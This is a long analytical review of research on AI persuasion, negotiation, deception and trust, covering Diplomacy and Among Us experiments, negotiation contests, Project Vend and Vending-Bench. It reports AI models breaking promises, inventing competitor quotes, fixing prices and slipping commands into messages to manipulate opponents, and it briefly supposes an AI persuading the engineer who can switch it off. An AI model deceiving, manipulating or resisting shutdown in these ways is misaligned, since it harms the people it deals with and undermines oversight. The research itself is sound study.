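The sceptics have a stronger case when a single message goes to a whole population. Most individual differences cancel out in a large audience, so detailed knowledge of each person's mind is little use to someone who has to say the same words to everybody. Persuasion therefore has more room to improve in private conversation than in public speeches.

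### Prediction without practice

A more specific objection is that language models learn from text to predict what people say and do, but get hardly any practice at trying to influence someone and seeing whether it worked. Similarly, a person who has watched a lot of tennis can correctly predict where most shots will land and still be unable to play.

Learning to predict people can even mislead a model about how to influence them. People tend to apologise when they expect to be forgiven, so in letters and novels forgiveness often follows an apology. A model trained on these texts may conclude that apologies produce forgiveness, but apologising to someone who is still furious could make things worse. To learn what an apology does, the model needs cases in which people apologised regardless of the other person's mood.

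People who make this objection think practice will remain expensive. Developers could hire many people for models to argue with, or let models practise on each other, but models respond to persuasion differently from people. The objectors expect even very advanced systems to have rather poor social skills unless general intelligence can make up for the lack of practice.

The 2025 experiments support part of this, because training models to imitate about 9,000 successful conversations didn't make them significantly more persuasive. Imitation is a poor substitute for practice, partly because some of those participants must simply have been easy to persuade. The reward model, which learned to predict results from both successes and failures, did make the open models more persuasive.

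But 56,283 conversations were enough to train it, and a company with a popular chatbot has vastly more. Some users tell a chatbot that they hold an opinion but are open to changing it, and some later write that the chatbot has convinced them. A company could use such exchanges to find out which replies persuade people. Doing this without telling the users would be ethically dubious but not especially expensive. Experiments also provide suitable data. When researchers randomly assign messages to people, they can measure the messages' effects, and Kolluri and colleagues have already gathered millions of such responses.

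Ordinary post-training also gives models some indirect practice at influencing people. Developers train them to produce replies that people rate highly, which teaches them what people like to hear. That helps with flattery, a common manipulation tactic, though pleasing someone isn't the same as changing their mind.

The objection is therefore a good reason to doubt that models will automatically gain social skill as they improve at mathematics or programming. It is a weaker reason to think that a developer couldn't deliberately build a manipulative model. It also applies less to persuasion by facts, which needs little social practice and which AI systems have already used to outperform champion debaters in typed conversation.

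### One machine with every persuader's style

Some people who believe in superhuman persuasion think it hardly needs any new abilities. Certain salespeople, preachers and cult leaders have been astonishingly good at winning over some people. Each of them had little effect on most people, but most people might be susceptible to someone. A machine that could imitate all of these persuaders and choose the right one for each listener would be more persuasive than any of them.

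How much a machine gains by combining the skills of several persuaders depends on whether they appeal to different people. Suppose ten persuaders can each convince 10 percent of the public. If each convinces a different tenth, the machine could convince everybody. If their appeal is independent, it could convince 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 percent. But if all ten convince the same gullible tenth, the machine could still convince only 10 percent.

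The machine also has to choose the right style for each person. If it picked at random, it would convince only 10 percent of people, the same as a single persuader. It could try one style after another, but a failed first attempt may make the person suspicious of the next. So this argument depends on a good model of the individual, and the small benefit of personal information in the 2025 experiments counts against it.

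One of the eight strategies in those experiments described six others to the model, including storytelling, deep canvassing and facts, and let it use any of them. This strategy should have done best if models could easily match styles to people, but the plain instruction to rely on facts did best. The runner-up improved on the basic instruction by only about 60 percent as much.

The models of 2025 may have been bad at choosing because nobody had trained them to do it, and a reward model that compared replies in different styles might do better. The strategies were also much tamer than a cult leader's methods, and a nine-minute conversation leaves little time to build the kind of hold that such a leader gains over months.

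## Are AI systems good at negotiation, alliances and deception?

In most of the persuasion experiments, one speaker tried to change the mind of one listener who had little to lose. Bargaining and alliances add conflicting interests, promises that either side may break, and a risk of being cheated. More capable AI systems generally do better in games and deals of this kind, but they aren't reliably better at resisting people who try to cheat them.

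### Cicero

In the board game Diplomacy, seven players compete for control of Europe. They negotiate in private before each set of moves, and then everyone's moves take effect at once. An attack usually needs another player's support, but promises aren't binding. A player who has promised to help Austria can attack it instead, and Austria finds out only when the moves are revealed.

Meta's Cicero was the first AI system to play Diplomacy at a human level. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (2022) describes how it combined a language model with a planning module. Cicero used its conversations to estimate what the other players believed and intended, planned its moves, and then wrote messages to support that plan. In an online league, it played 40 games against 82 people and sent an average of 130 messages per game. It scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top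 10 percent of players with more than one game.

Cicero's success at Diplomacy may owe little to its messages. A later analysis by Wongkamjan and others, cited in Duffy, Paech and colleagues' *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025), found that Cicero won mainly through better strategy rather than better communication. A strong planner can win at Diplomacy while negotiating no better than the other players, so a high rank is weak evidence of social skill.

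### Chatbots at the same game

Duffy and colleagues built software that lets ordinary language models play the full game of Diplomacy without special training. Each model they tested played France in 20 games against six copies of Devstral-Small, a model with 24 billion parameters. The score combined how long France survived, how much territory it held and how early it won.

OpenAI's o3 scored highest, at 41.2. Kimi K2 scored 40.6, and the weakest model scored 29.4. Across 12 models, scores correlated fairly strongly (0.65) with ratings on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two chatbots' answers. Those ratings are an imperfect measure of general ability, because people also vote for a style they like.

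Some of o3's success comes from tactics rather than negotiation. When the researchers banned messages, o3 beat Kimi K2 by 3.1 points. With messages allowed, the gap was only 0.65 points, which could easily be chance. Duffy and colleagues suspect that o3's friendships lowered its score. It stayed on good terms with its neighbours even as its army grew, and may then have been reluctant to take territory from them.

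Duffy and colleagues also tracked four models' promises over eight games each. Gemini 2.5 Flash broke 35 percent of its promises and Kimi K2 broke 51 percent, with no clear relation to model size. The models usually kept promises to stay neutral, but broke 66 to 76 percent of their promises to support another player's units. The researchers think the models were keeping the promises that required the least sacrifice. But the models often wrote invalid support orders, so some of the broken promises were probably mistakes.

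In a separate test, every other country began as an enemy of Turkey, and the model playing Turkey had one round of talks to improve relations. Lies and sincere apologies worked much better than appeals to reason, fairness or empathy. A message posing as an administrator's command and ordering the recipient to obey improved relations more than twice as much as the next best method. But the targets were all copies of one small model, and few people would obey such a command.

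### Impostors

Hidden-role games test deception more directly. In Among Us, most players are crew members with tasks to finish, but one or more are secretly impostors who kill the crew. The players meet to discuss who the impostors are and vote on whom to expel. An impostor has to explain where it was and turn suspicion on someone else.

*Lies We Can See* (2026) cites O'Gara (2023), who found that stronger models deceived more effectively because they argued more persuasively in discussions. More recent results are less impressive. Milkowski (2026), in *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, analysed 1,100 games of Among Us between AI agents. The impostors mostly gave vague or evasive answers rather than outright lies. They did this more under pressure, but it rarely helped them win.

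Evasion may still be useful. Impostors probably become evasive when others already suspect them, and an impostor under suspicion is likely to lose no matter what it says.

Win rates can also fail to show progress. If the same model plays every role and gets better at both lying and spotting lies, impostors may win exactly as often as before. The evolutionary arms race between speakers and listeners raised the same problem. To test whether stronger models lie better, researchers have to change only the model playing the impostor, and to test whether they detect lies better, only the model playing the crew.

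### Does it pay to be nice?

In *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025) held a competition in which 253 people from more than 50 countries wrote instructions for AI negotiators. Every negotiator faced every other, in about 120,000 negotiations. In one scenario, a buyer and a seller haggled over the price of a chair, so one side's gain was the other's loss. The other two scenarios, between a landlord and a tenant and between a recruiter and a job candidate, involved several issues, so both sides could gain by giving way on what they cared about less.

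Another model rated each set of instructions from 0 to 100 for warmth (friendliness and empathy) and dominance (assertiveness and self-interest). The regression results give the following predictions for the scenarios with several issues. In each pair of columns, one trait goes from 0 to 100 while the other stays at 50.

| | Coldest | Warmest | Least dominant | Most dominant |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
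| Negotiations that end in a deal | 57% | 73% | 65% | 66% |
| Average points, including failed negotiations | 1,213 | 1,472 | 1,329 | 1,357 |
| Average points when there is a deal | 1,825 | 1,764 | 1,774 | 1,815 |

Warm negotiators gave up about 3 percent per deal but gained more overall because their negotiations failed less often. Dominant negotiators got slightly more from each deal but had no significant advantage overall. In the negotiation over the chair, neither trait significantly affected negotiators' gains. Warmth and dominance explained less than 1 percent of the variation in points between individual negotiations.

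The negotiator that gained the most for itself slipped commands into its messages that made its opponents reveal their limits, then pressed them with questions whenever they offered less. Its opponents rated the experience among the worst in the competition. The overall winner had instructions to prepare in detail before it spoke, by working out its priorities, its walk-away price and what the other side probably wanted. It reached a deal in 81 percent of its negotiations and ranked near the top both for its own gains and for the impression it left.

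All the negotiators ran on the same small model, GPT-4o-mini, so the competition compared methods and did not test whether a more capable model bargains better.

### Does a stronger model get a better price?

In December 2025, Anthropic, which makes Claude, tested AI negotiation with goods its own employees wanted to sell. Claude interviewed 69 employees about what they would sell and buy, and AI agents then bargained for them without further instructions (*Project Deal*, 2026). In two of the four runs, each employee had an even chance of being represented by Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's leading model at the time, or Haiku 4.5, its smallest.

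People with Opus, the better model, completed about two more deals on average than people with Haiku. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku as the seller and paid $2.45 less as the buyer. The average price was about $20, so these differences were roughly 12 or 13 percent. In one case, Haiku sold a broken folding bicycle for $38, while Opus sold it to the same buyer for $65.

The employees hardly noticed the difference. They rated deals by the two models as about equally fair, 4.05 and 4.06 on a seven-point scale where 4 is perfectly fair. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one of the mixed runs and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 with Haiku. If people had no preference, a split at least that uneven would occur about a third of the time.

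Some employees had asked for aggressive bargaining and others for friendliness. Aggressive instructions made no significant difference to prices after Anthropic adjusted for the higher asking prices set by the people who gave them. This fits the small effect of dominance in the competition. Other instructions may still matter, because the competition's winner had a method of preparation as well as a tone of voice.

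This is the clearest evidence that bargaining improves with general ability, although it compares only two models from one company. The models were also bargaining with each other. A human seller might have noticed that Haiku conceded easily and charged it even more, or might have refused to bargain with a machine.

### The shopkeeper who gave things away

Anthropic's models have done much worse when people set out to exploit them. In the first phase of *Project Vend*, a version of Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in the company's office for about a month in 2025. It chose the stock, set prices and talked to customers by text message. Staff talked it into giving them discounts, free crisps and a free tungsten cube, and it sold other metal cubes at a loss. It also missed chances to make money, such as a customer's offer of $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that cost $15.

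One employee asked Claudius why it gave a 25 percent discount to Anthropic staff when they made up 99 percent of its customers. Claudius called this an excellent point and announced that it would end the discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reported on a second phase that December. The company ran Claudius on the newer Sonnet 4 and 4.5 and gave it better software, instructions to check costs before quoting a price, and an AI manager called Seymour Cash. Weeks with losses mostly disappeared. Discounts fell by about 80 percent, but the manager approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them, and refunds tripled.

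Claudius was still easy to fool. During a vote on a name for the manager, an employee claimed without evidence that his whole part of the company had voted for "Big Dawg", and Claudius believed him. After another suggestion, it announced that a staff member called Mihir was now the actual chief executive. When Anthropic lent the system to the *Wall Street Journal*, according to an account republished by To Vima, Claudius gave away nearly all its stock within days, including a PlayStation 5 that journalists had persuaded it to buy for "marketing purposes".

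### What gullibility says about social skill

In the vote, Claudius seems to have missed the trick, since it accepted a claim that it could have checked. With the discount codes, it seems more to have seen the problem and given in anyway, because it could explain what was wrong with them but kept offering them. Its poor track of earlier decisions may have contributed.

Anthropic suspects that many of the problems came from training the models to be helpful. This makes sense, because a chatbot is normally supposed to serve the person it talks to, whereas some customers will take advantage of a shopkeeper that habitually says yes. A very perceptive person who hated disappointing anyone might run the shop just as badly.

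Claudius also faced an unusual number of people determined to trick it. A shopkeeper that resists 99 percent of attempts has only about a 50 percent chance (0.99⁶⁹) of resisting 69 independent ones in a row. A human shopkeeper would probably have banned the worst customers long before that. The number of attempts excuses an occasional lapse, but not the loss of nearly all the stock in a few days.

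So gullibility is good evidence that a system lacks part of social skill, because reading people includes noticing when they are lying. It is weaker evidence about how well the system can influence others. In the same autumn that journalists talked Claudius into giving away its stock, Hackenburg and colleagues began the experiments in which Claude and other models out-argued champion debaters.

### Newer models

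Andon Labs, which ran the shops with Anthropic, also tests models in a simulation. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes how each model manages a vending business for a simulated year and negotiates with suppliers, some of whom try to exploit it. According to Futurism, Claude Opus 4.6 turned $500 into just over $8,000 on average, compared with just under $5,500 for Gemini 3 Pro. In a version called Arena, where several models compete at one location, Claude Opus 4.6 also formed a cartel to fix prices.

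Progress since then has been uneven. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* reports that Opus 4.8 earned much less than earlier Opus models, negotiated worse than Opus 4.7 and sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers. In one run it spent over $9,000 on a "membership" that sounded worthless. Andon Labs also found none of the deception or power-seeking it had seen in other recent Claude models. Honesty may rule out some useful bluffs, but it doesn't explain why Opus 4.8 believed swindlers. Perhaps the same training made it both more honest and more trusting, though nobody has shown this.

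The next models were deceptive again. In Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, Claude Fable 5 falsely told a supplier that a competitor had quoted a lower price, and planned to make a rival dependent on it for stock. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Claude Opus 5 also invented competing quotes and broke 11 truces with its rivals, while GPT broke two and Kimi broke one.

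Readiness to deceive didn't guarantee success. According to the Japanese technology site TechFeed, Opus 5 ranked first when it ran its business alone, with about $11,200. In the July 2026 Arena round, it finished second with about $7,000, behind GPT-5.6 Sol with about $7,400.

### Do these skills rise together?

If one general ability controlled all these skills, each more capable model should bargain better, deceive better and be harder to cheat. Bargaining fits this pattern best. Opus 4.5 beat Haiku 4.5, and stronger models generally did better at Diplomacy, although Opus 4.8 regressed. Successive Claude models have become less willing to deceive and then more willing again, and at least one was much easier to defraud than its predecessor.

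Nobody seems to have put a large set of models through the same tests of argument, bargaining and deception, so the overall correlation between these skills is unknown. A few models appear in several studies. Claude Opus 4.6 was the most persuasive model against human debaters and also did well in the vending simulation, which suggests some of these skills occur together. Kimi K2 did best in English conversations about emotional problems and nearly won at Diplomacy, but it broke more promises than the other three models that Duffy and colleagues tracked.

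These skills therefore seem to improve unevenly. General ability helps a model find good arguments and good prices, while its developer's training strongly influences whether it lies and how easily it gives in. This makes such faults easier to correct than if they came from a lack of intelligence. A company could train its next AI shopkeeper to be much harder to cheat without making it better at mathematics, much as new post-training made GPT-4o more persuasive.

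## How far can people be persuaded at all?

Most adults are warier than the AI shopkeeper that believed far too much of what its customers told it and gave away its stock. Some researchers think this wariness severely limits persuasion, however intelligent the persuader. Dozens of field experiments support their view, finding that election campaigns changed hardly any votes. But since 2024, conversations of a few minutes with AI systems have weakened people's conspiracy beliefs, which are notoriously hard to correct.

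### How people check what they hear

In *Epistemic Vigilance*, Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010) propose that humans have a set of mental checks on whom and what to believe, which they call epistemic vigilance. People learn a great deal from each other, but speakers sometimes gain by misleading their listeners. If listeners believed everything, they reason, liars would exploit them until listening no longer benefited them.

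One way listeners check a claim is by comparing it with what they already believe. Suppose you think Gil is a doctor, and Lucy tells you he is 22. Medical training takes years, so you have to doubt either what Lucy said or that Gil is a doctor, and you will probably give up whichever belief you hold less firmly. This check takes little effort because it uses only the few beliefs that came to mind while you were making sense of the sentence, so it can miss a conflict with something you know but weren't thinking about.

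Listeners also judge arguments, so a good reason can persuade someone who wouldn't simply take the speaker's word. For example, Andy remarks that his friend Steve doesn't seem to have a girlfriend. Barbara thinks Steve does, but expects Andy to disagree if she just says so. Instead, she mentions that Steve has been visiting New York a lot. Andy accepts this fact and may draw her conclusion from it himself, without having to trust her opinion about Steve.

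Finally, people judge whether the speaker knows the truth and wants to share it. A brother who is good at poker may know that you should fold, but you shouldn't believe him if he is playing against you. People judge this much better from a speaker's record and motives than from his manner. Sperber and colleagues cite research in which even trained observers struggled to spot lies from behaviour, and adults had trouble telling when three-year-olds were lying.

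Some psychologists think people believe first and check later. Daniel Gilbert and his colleagues showed volunteers statements supposedly about Hopi words, such as "A Monishna is a star", and then told them whether each was true. Volunteers who were distracted at that moment tended to remember false statements as true. Sperber and colleagues reply that none of the volunteers had a reason to care what a monishna was. When other researchers used statements whose falsehood would matter, such as "Patrick is a good father", volunteers did not automatically believe them.

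In *Not Born Yesterday* (2020), the cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier uses these checks to explain why mass persuasion is so difficult. He told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that someone who sees an advert on the underground suspects the advertiser's motives, can't judge its competence and gets no extended argument. They can only compare the message with what they already believe, so the advert mostly works on people who already half agree.

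Mercier thinks people are open to good arguments. He says they readily give up a wrong answer to a logic puzzle, even one they felt sure of, when someone shows them why it's wrong. In *Hugo Mercier on why gullibility and misinformation are overrated*, the published highlights of the interview, he argues that vigilance lets humans accept far more information from each other than chimpanzees do. The limit he sees on persuasion therefore applies when there is neither trust nor a good argument.

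### Campaigns that change almost no votes

In *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (2017), Kalla and Broockman analysed 40 existing field experiments on American campaigns and added nine studies of their own. In most of these experiments, a real campaign contacted randomly chosen voters by post, telephone, advertising or a knock on the door, and researchers compared their choices with those of voters the campaign hadn't contacted. Political scientists use "minimal effects" for the view that such contact changes very few votes.

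| Contest and timing | Average effect on support | 95 percent interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| General election, contact in the last two months | 0.13 points | −0.29 to 0.55 |
| The same, personal contact only, with the new studies | 0.58 points | −0.50 to 1.66 |
| General election, earlier contact, measured at once | 2.13 points | −0.20 to 4.45 |
| General election, earlier contact, measured later | −0.59 points | −2.52 to 1.35 |
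| Primary election | 4.51 points | −1.40 to 10.42 |
| Ballot measure | 3.23 points | 1.44 to 5.03 |

Each point here is roughly one vote per hundred people contacted, so the first row means that campaigns won about one vote for every 800 contacts, or one for every 175 on the most optimistic reading.

For the new experiments, the canvassing group Working America invited voters to take online surveys that covered many subjects besides politics. Its canvassers later knocked on their doors and gave those who answered either a political message or an unrelated one. The comparison included only people who had opened the door, so differences between people who answer and people who don't couldn't distort the result.

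Poor canvassing doesn't explain the near-zero effects, because the same organisation raised support for its candidate by about 11 points in Philadelphia's 2015 Democratic primary for mayor. Kalla and Broockman think the effects differ because primary voters have less information to base their choice on. Near a general election, voters know each candidate's party and have heard most of the arguments. In a primary, all the candidates belong to the same party, so a canvasser's information can make more difference. Timing matters too. Working America's canvass in Ohio in August and September 2016 won support for the Democratic Senate candidate, but that gain had disappeared by election day.

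These results are good evidence that one more contact from an ordinary campaign does little. They don't show the limit of what a much better persuader could do, and Kalla and Broockman accept that campaigns might develop more effective messages. Some voters also seem easier to persuade than others. Working America used early experiments to find these voters, and in one state this brought an extra 5.6 votes per 100 conversations in the presidential race, according to Kalla and Broockman's summary for campaigners. That estimate is less reliable, because the follow-up compared changes over time between voters the canvassers had reached and voters they hadn't, without random assignment.

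### Conversations that move people further

In 2024, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand published experiments in which Americans who believed a conspiracy theory discussed it with GPT-4 Turbo. Each person explained the theory and the evidence for it, and the model replied to that evidence. Belief fell by about 20 percent on average, so someone who started at 80 out of 100 would end at about 64. The drop was still there two months later.

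*Just the Facts* (2026) puts the effects in those experiments at 0.79 and 1.15 standard deviations. Even at the lower figure, a person picked at random from those who had argued with the AI would, about 71 percent of the time, show a bigger fall than a person picked at random from the comparison group.

The original participants thought they were talking to a neutral AI, which might have lowered their guard. In the newer experiments, researchers told people that the AI was trying to persuade them, and the effect persisted. It also persisted when they called the exchange a debate, halved the length of the AI's replies, or replaced the conversation with a single message tailored to the person's belief. If the effect came from rapport, the single message should have done much worse. *Just the Facts* concludes that the AI succeeds mainly by supplying relevant, well-reasoned counterevidence. *Reducing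 belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) applies the method to theories about events that are still developing.

Party loyalty makes elections a harder test of persuasion. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025), AI models argued for one of the two leading candidates in the American, Canadian and Polish elections of 2024 and 2025. Conversations of only three to five rounds moved preferences by about 4 points on a 100-point scale in the United States and by up to about 10 in Canada and Poland, which is more than video adverts usually achieve.

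Much of this political persuasion wears off. Lin and colleagues found that about a third of the effect remained more than a month later. In Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 experiments on British policy, 36 to 42 percent remained after a month, so a 10-point shift would have shrunk to about 4 points. A single follow-up can't show whether the remaining effect then fades or lasts.

The fall in conspiracy beliefs lasted longer, possibly because people keep hearing both sides of a political question, while hardly anyone tries to talk a stranger back into a conspiracy theory. A decisive fact may also be easier to remember than the balance of a long argument about housing.

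### How both results can be true

Part of the gap between the campaign experiments and the AI experiments comes from what they measure. Imagine an electorate in which 90 percent of voters rate their preference between 0 and 20 or between 80 and 100, and the other 10 percent are spread evenly between 20 and 80. If a conversation moves everyone up by 4 points, only the people between 46 and 50 cross the middle:

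10% × 4 / 60 ≈ 0.7%.

If a third of the shift lasts until election day, the share is about 0.2 percent. Both figures fall within Kalla and Broockman's interval for personal contact. A clear change in average attitude can therefore have almost no visible effect on the vote.

This can't be the whole explanation, though. In their own studies, Kalla and Broockman also asked voters how favourably they saw the candidates. In the experiments measured in the last two months before the 2016 election, the combined effect on favourability was −0.005 standard deviations, and the upper end of the interval was about 0.03. In the imaginary electorate, a 4-point shift is about 0.1 standard deviations. So the AI conversations seem to have moved people more than canvassers did.

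Epistemic vigilance helps explain why. A listener can judge a slogan only by whether it fits what he already believes. A canvasser near election day mostly repeats arguments the listener has already heard. An AI can answer his particular objection with several facts that are new to him. If those facts seem plausible and support the conclusion, his own checks give him reason to accept it. He can accept it without trusting the AI's motives, as Andy could with Barbara's remark about New York. According to Nature Asia (2025), the participants in Lin and colleagues' experiments knew that the AI would try to persuade them.

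Campaigns have to get people's attention, but participants in the experiments had agreed to take part and read the replies. Some of the AI's advantage over a leaflet must come from this difference. It explains the advantage over canvassers less well, because Kalla and Broockman counted only voters who had come to the door.

The limit that vigilance puts on persuasion therefore varies. For an honest persuader, it depends partly on how good the case is. The evidence that the Moon landings happened is overwhelming, so someone who doubts them could in principle change their mind a great deal. The honest case for raising the pension age is mixed, so once an AI has found the best arguments for it, a more intelligent AI may have little to add.

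### When the facts are false

A dishonest persuader can invent evidence that is more convincing than the real evidence. Listeners check a claim against what they already know, so they will reject the claim that there is a white elephant around the corner but may accept a made-up statistic about a subject they have never studied.

In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (2026), 3,996 Americans each discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a leading model, which argued either for or against it. The models' instructions allowed them to lie. The models raised belief substantially when they argued for the theory and lowered it substantially when they argued against it, and the truth had no consistent advantage. People who heard the case for the conspiracy found the AI more informative and collaborative, and trusted AI more afterward.

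This weakens the hope that the success of factual argument would mainly help the truth. But the participants began undecided, so the experiments don't show that an AI could convert a firm disbeliever, who holds more beliefs that contradict a false claim. Large changes of belief were also more common when the AI argued against the conspiracy. A later correction undid the effect of arguing for it, though in ordinary life people may never receive one.

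The title suggests one remedy, that developers make sure their models tell the truth. Instructions alone may not be enough. In a commentary that Nature Asia quotes, Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai note that AI persuasion can spread "uneven inaccuracies" even when people explicitly tell the models to be truthful.

### Swindlers and cults

People sometimes give strangers their savings, or leave their families for a preacher. These cases show that influence can move some people much further than a few points on a scale. But they are weak evidence that anyone can be persuaded of anything, because we mostly hear about the people who gave in.

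Suppose a swindler telephones 10,000 people and 20 of them, or 0.2 percent, send money. An AI three times as good would find 60 victims but still fail with 99.4 percent. The improvement matters a great deal if the AI can take money from anyone it can fool. If it needs one particular person, such as the engineer who can switch it off, its chance of success on one call is still only 0.6 percent. Real targets differ in how easy they are to fool, though, and a persuader who studied one person for months might do better.

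Mercier thinks cults depend less on persuasion than people assume. In his account, most recruits join because they like the company or because friends have already joined, and they adopt the doctrine later. He also points to the Korean War, when Chinese and North Korean captors starved, beat and lectured prisoners to convert them to communism. They had almost no lasting success, so exhaustion apparently didn't make the prisoners easier to persuade. This is evidence against a secret technique that works on everyone, but the prisoners had every reason to hate their captors, so it is weak evidence about a persuader who seems friendly and useful.

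Financial schemes are harder for Mercier to explain. His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, raised day trading, in which most amateurs lose money, and multilevel marketing, in which members pay to join a sales network and earn mainly by recruiting others. Mercier compares day trading to gambling and says people are drawn to it without anyone talking them into it. That seems fair, but it doesn't easily apply to multilevel marketing, where recruiters do talk people into joining and, as Wiblin says, only the first few percent to join can hope to profit.

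A review of Mercier's book on the blog Traditions of Conflict accepts that people resist new ideas by default but argues that he underestimates self-interested manipulation and deception. The schemes support this criticism. A swindler can pass the check on the source by faking expertise and goodwill, and a recruiter who is also a friend doesn't need to fake the goodwill. People are also bad at spotting liars from their manner.

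### From opinions to actions

Mercier separates beliefs that guide what people do from beliefs that they hold sincerely but hardly act on. An official who has seen her boss shredding documents is frightened and keeps quiet, or contacts a journalist anonymously. Someone who has read online that the same agency murders its critics may repeat the claim under his own name. He may be just as confident as the official, but he doesn't act as if he expects to be murdered. Mercier thinks people check a claim less carefully when being wrong would do them little harm.

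If he's right, many of the AI experiments measured persuasion when people were least guarded, because changing a private rating has no consequences for them. We should then expect smaller effects on actions that are expensive or hard to reverse. But this is a prediction from his theory, so the sceptics can't treat it as a result.

Mercier's distinction can also make his theory too hard to disprove. He can say that people don't act on a foolish belief when it is harmless, and that when they make a harmful mistake, they were inclined to make it anyway and nobody persuaded them. A fair test would have to specify in advance which actions count as the result of persuasion.

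*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* comes a little closer to measuring behaviour, because its participants also wrote mock social media posts about the conspiracy. Talking to an AI that argued against the theory greatly improved the posts. Talking to one that argued for it changed what people believed but had little effect on what they posted. Perhaps they were willing to raise their private rating of the theory on the AI's word but wanted better grounds before repeating it to others. Even a real post is a much smaller step than resigning from a job or handing over a password.

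## Can an AI without a body, a reputation or a shared past earn deep trust?

People usually want to know who is asking before they hand over a password or quit a job at someone's urging. This epistemic vigilance includes judging speakers by their record and motives. Sceptics think an AI can give people little evidence of either, because it has no body, no life history and no past with the person it is talking to.

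### What a friend has that a machine lacks

Suppose a climber asks her partner of ten years whether a rope is safe. She believes him partly because he will be hanging from the same rope. The other members of their club know how careful he is, and he would lose their friendship if he lied. He also once gave up a summit to help her down after she broke her ankle. A chatbot could give the same answer, but it couldn't fall and has never given up anything for her.

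Economists would call the rescue a costly signal, meaning an act that is good evidence of a trait because people without the trait would think the act demanded too great a sacrifice. A partner who cared only about summits would have kept climbing. The words "I care about you" are weak evidence, because a swindler can type them as easily as a friend can, and a language model can type them to anyone.

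The fear of losing a reputation supports trust only up to a point. If a builder expects to earn £30,000 from future customers who would avoid a cheat, he has a good reason not to steal a £2,000 deposit but less reason not to steal £100,000. An anonymous account that its owner can replace in a minute gives people almost no reason to trust it.

Authority depends on other people too. If engineers copied a general's mind perfectly into a computer, the copy would have all her knowledge and charm, but her soldiers would still take their orders from her. This is the strongest part of Patel's argument that intelligence isn't power. The copy might gain power if the general told her staff to obey it, or if it won them over as she once did, but either way it would need other people's cooperation.

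People use the word "trust" for several things that don't always occur together. Attachment is an emotional bond, as when someone enjoys an AI's company and misses it when it's gone. Reliance means using an AI's information and following its advice. High-stakes trust means acting on someone's word, for example by moving one's savings, when a lie would do serious harm. A man can love his brother but refuse to lend him money, or rely every day on a satnav he feels nothing for.

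### Feeling close to a machine

In *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues, 2026), 492 students in Germany spent 15 minutes exchanging written answers to a series of questions with a partner. The partner's answers were all written in advance, some by real students and the rest by PaLM 2, an old Google model, which answered as six students it had invented. Participants then rated how close they felt to the partner by choosing one of nine pictures of two increasingly overlapping circles.

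When the questions were personal and participants thought their partner was human, they felt closer to the AI's characters (4.48) than to the real students (3.85). If we picked one participant from each group at random, the one who read the AI's answers would feel closer about 60 percent of the time. Small talk produced no significant difference.

The AI's answers contained more words about the self, feelings and relationships, and participants felt closer to partners who disclosed more. Confiding in a stranger normally signals some trust, because it carries a small risk that the stranger will mock you or repeat what you said. PaLM 2 faced no such risk and its memories were invented, but its disclosures still helped participants feel close to it.

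Telling participants that their partner was an AI lowered average closeness from 4.17 to 3.72 and shortened their answers by about 8 percent. Closeness still rose by about a point during the exchange. The AI's lead disappeared, since the reported averages imply closeness of about 3.7 for both the AI's answers and the real students'. But Kleinert and colleagues found no statistically significant evidence that the label changed the size of the AI's lead, so it is uncertain whether the label removed that lead.

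Participants also played a game in which they could entrust real money to their partner. This could have shown whether closeness leads to trust, but 47 percent sent the maximum amount, so the game couldn't reveal differences between the groups and the researchers left it out of their analysis.

An AI label seems to matter less for arguments than for closeness or sympathy. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, had 1,601 Americans read a message by GPT-4o in favour of one of four policies. They told some readers that an expert AI model had written it, told others that a human policy expert had, and told the rest nothing. The messages raised support by 9.74 percentage points on average. Support rose about 1 point less with the AI label than with the human label, a difference that could be due to chance (the interval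 runs from 2.9 points less to 0.8 points more).

Arguments can persuade people who don't trust their source, so this result is weak evidence about deep trust. Gallegos and colleagues also chose policies on which few people have firm views, and the AI label made the arguments about 3 points less persuasive among older readers. Earlier results were mixed. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the research, describes one experiment in which arguments labelled as AI-written persuaded significantly less than identical arguments labelled as human.

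### A month of conversations

Fifteen minutes is too short to create a shared past. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) had 2,028 British adults talk to an AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They adjusted the internal workings of Llama-3.1-70B to make versions whose manner ranged from cold and formal to warm and eager for a relationship.

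People who had the warmer versions felt sadder each week when the conversations ended, by 6 points on a 100-point scale. At the end of the month, participants could spend extra time saying goodbye to the AI, and 44 percent did. Their odds of doing so were twice those of people in a separate study who had talked to it only once.

Participants felt less understood by the AI as the weeks went by. At first, they rated the warmer versions 11 points more engaging than the others, but that lead shrank to 4 points. About 23 percent of participants came to want the AI more while liking it less. The warmer versions had no detectable effect on participants' emotional or social health. Moderate warmth worked best, and the most relationship-seeking version put people off.

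The study tested the value of a shared past fairly directly by giving some participants, chosen at random, a version that could draw on their earlier conversations. They noticed its memory, rating it 84 out of 100, compared with 33 for the version without access. Yet this mostly made no difference to how much they liked the AI or how attached they became. Even among versions without access to past conversations, the warmer ones seemed 13 points more personalised than the colder ones. So a friendly manner can create some of the impression that an AI knows you. But the climber values her partner for what he did for her, and remembering a chat is a poor substitute for that.

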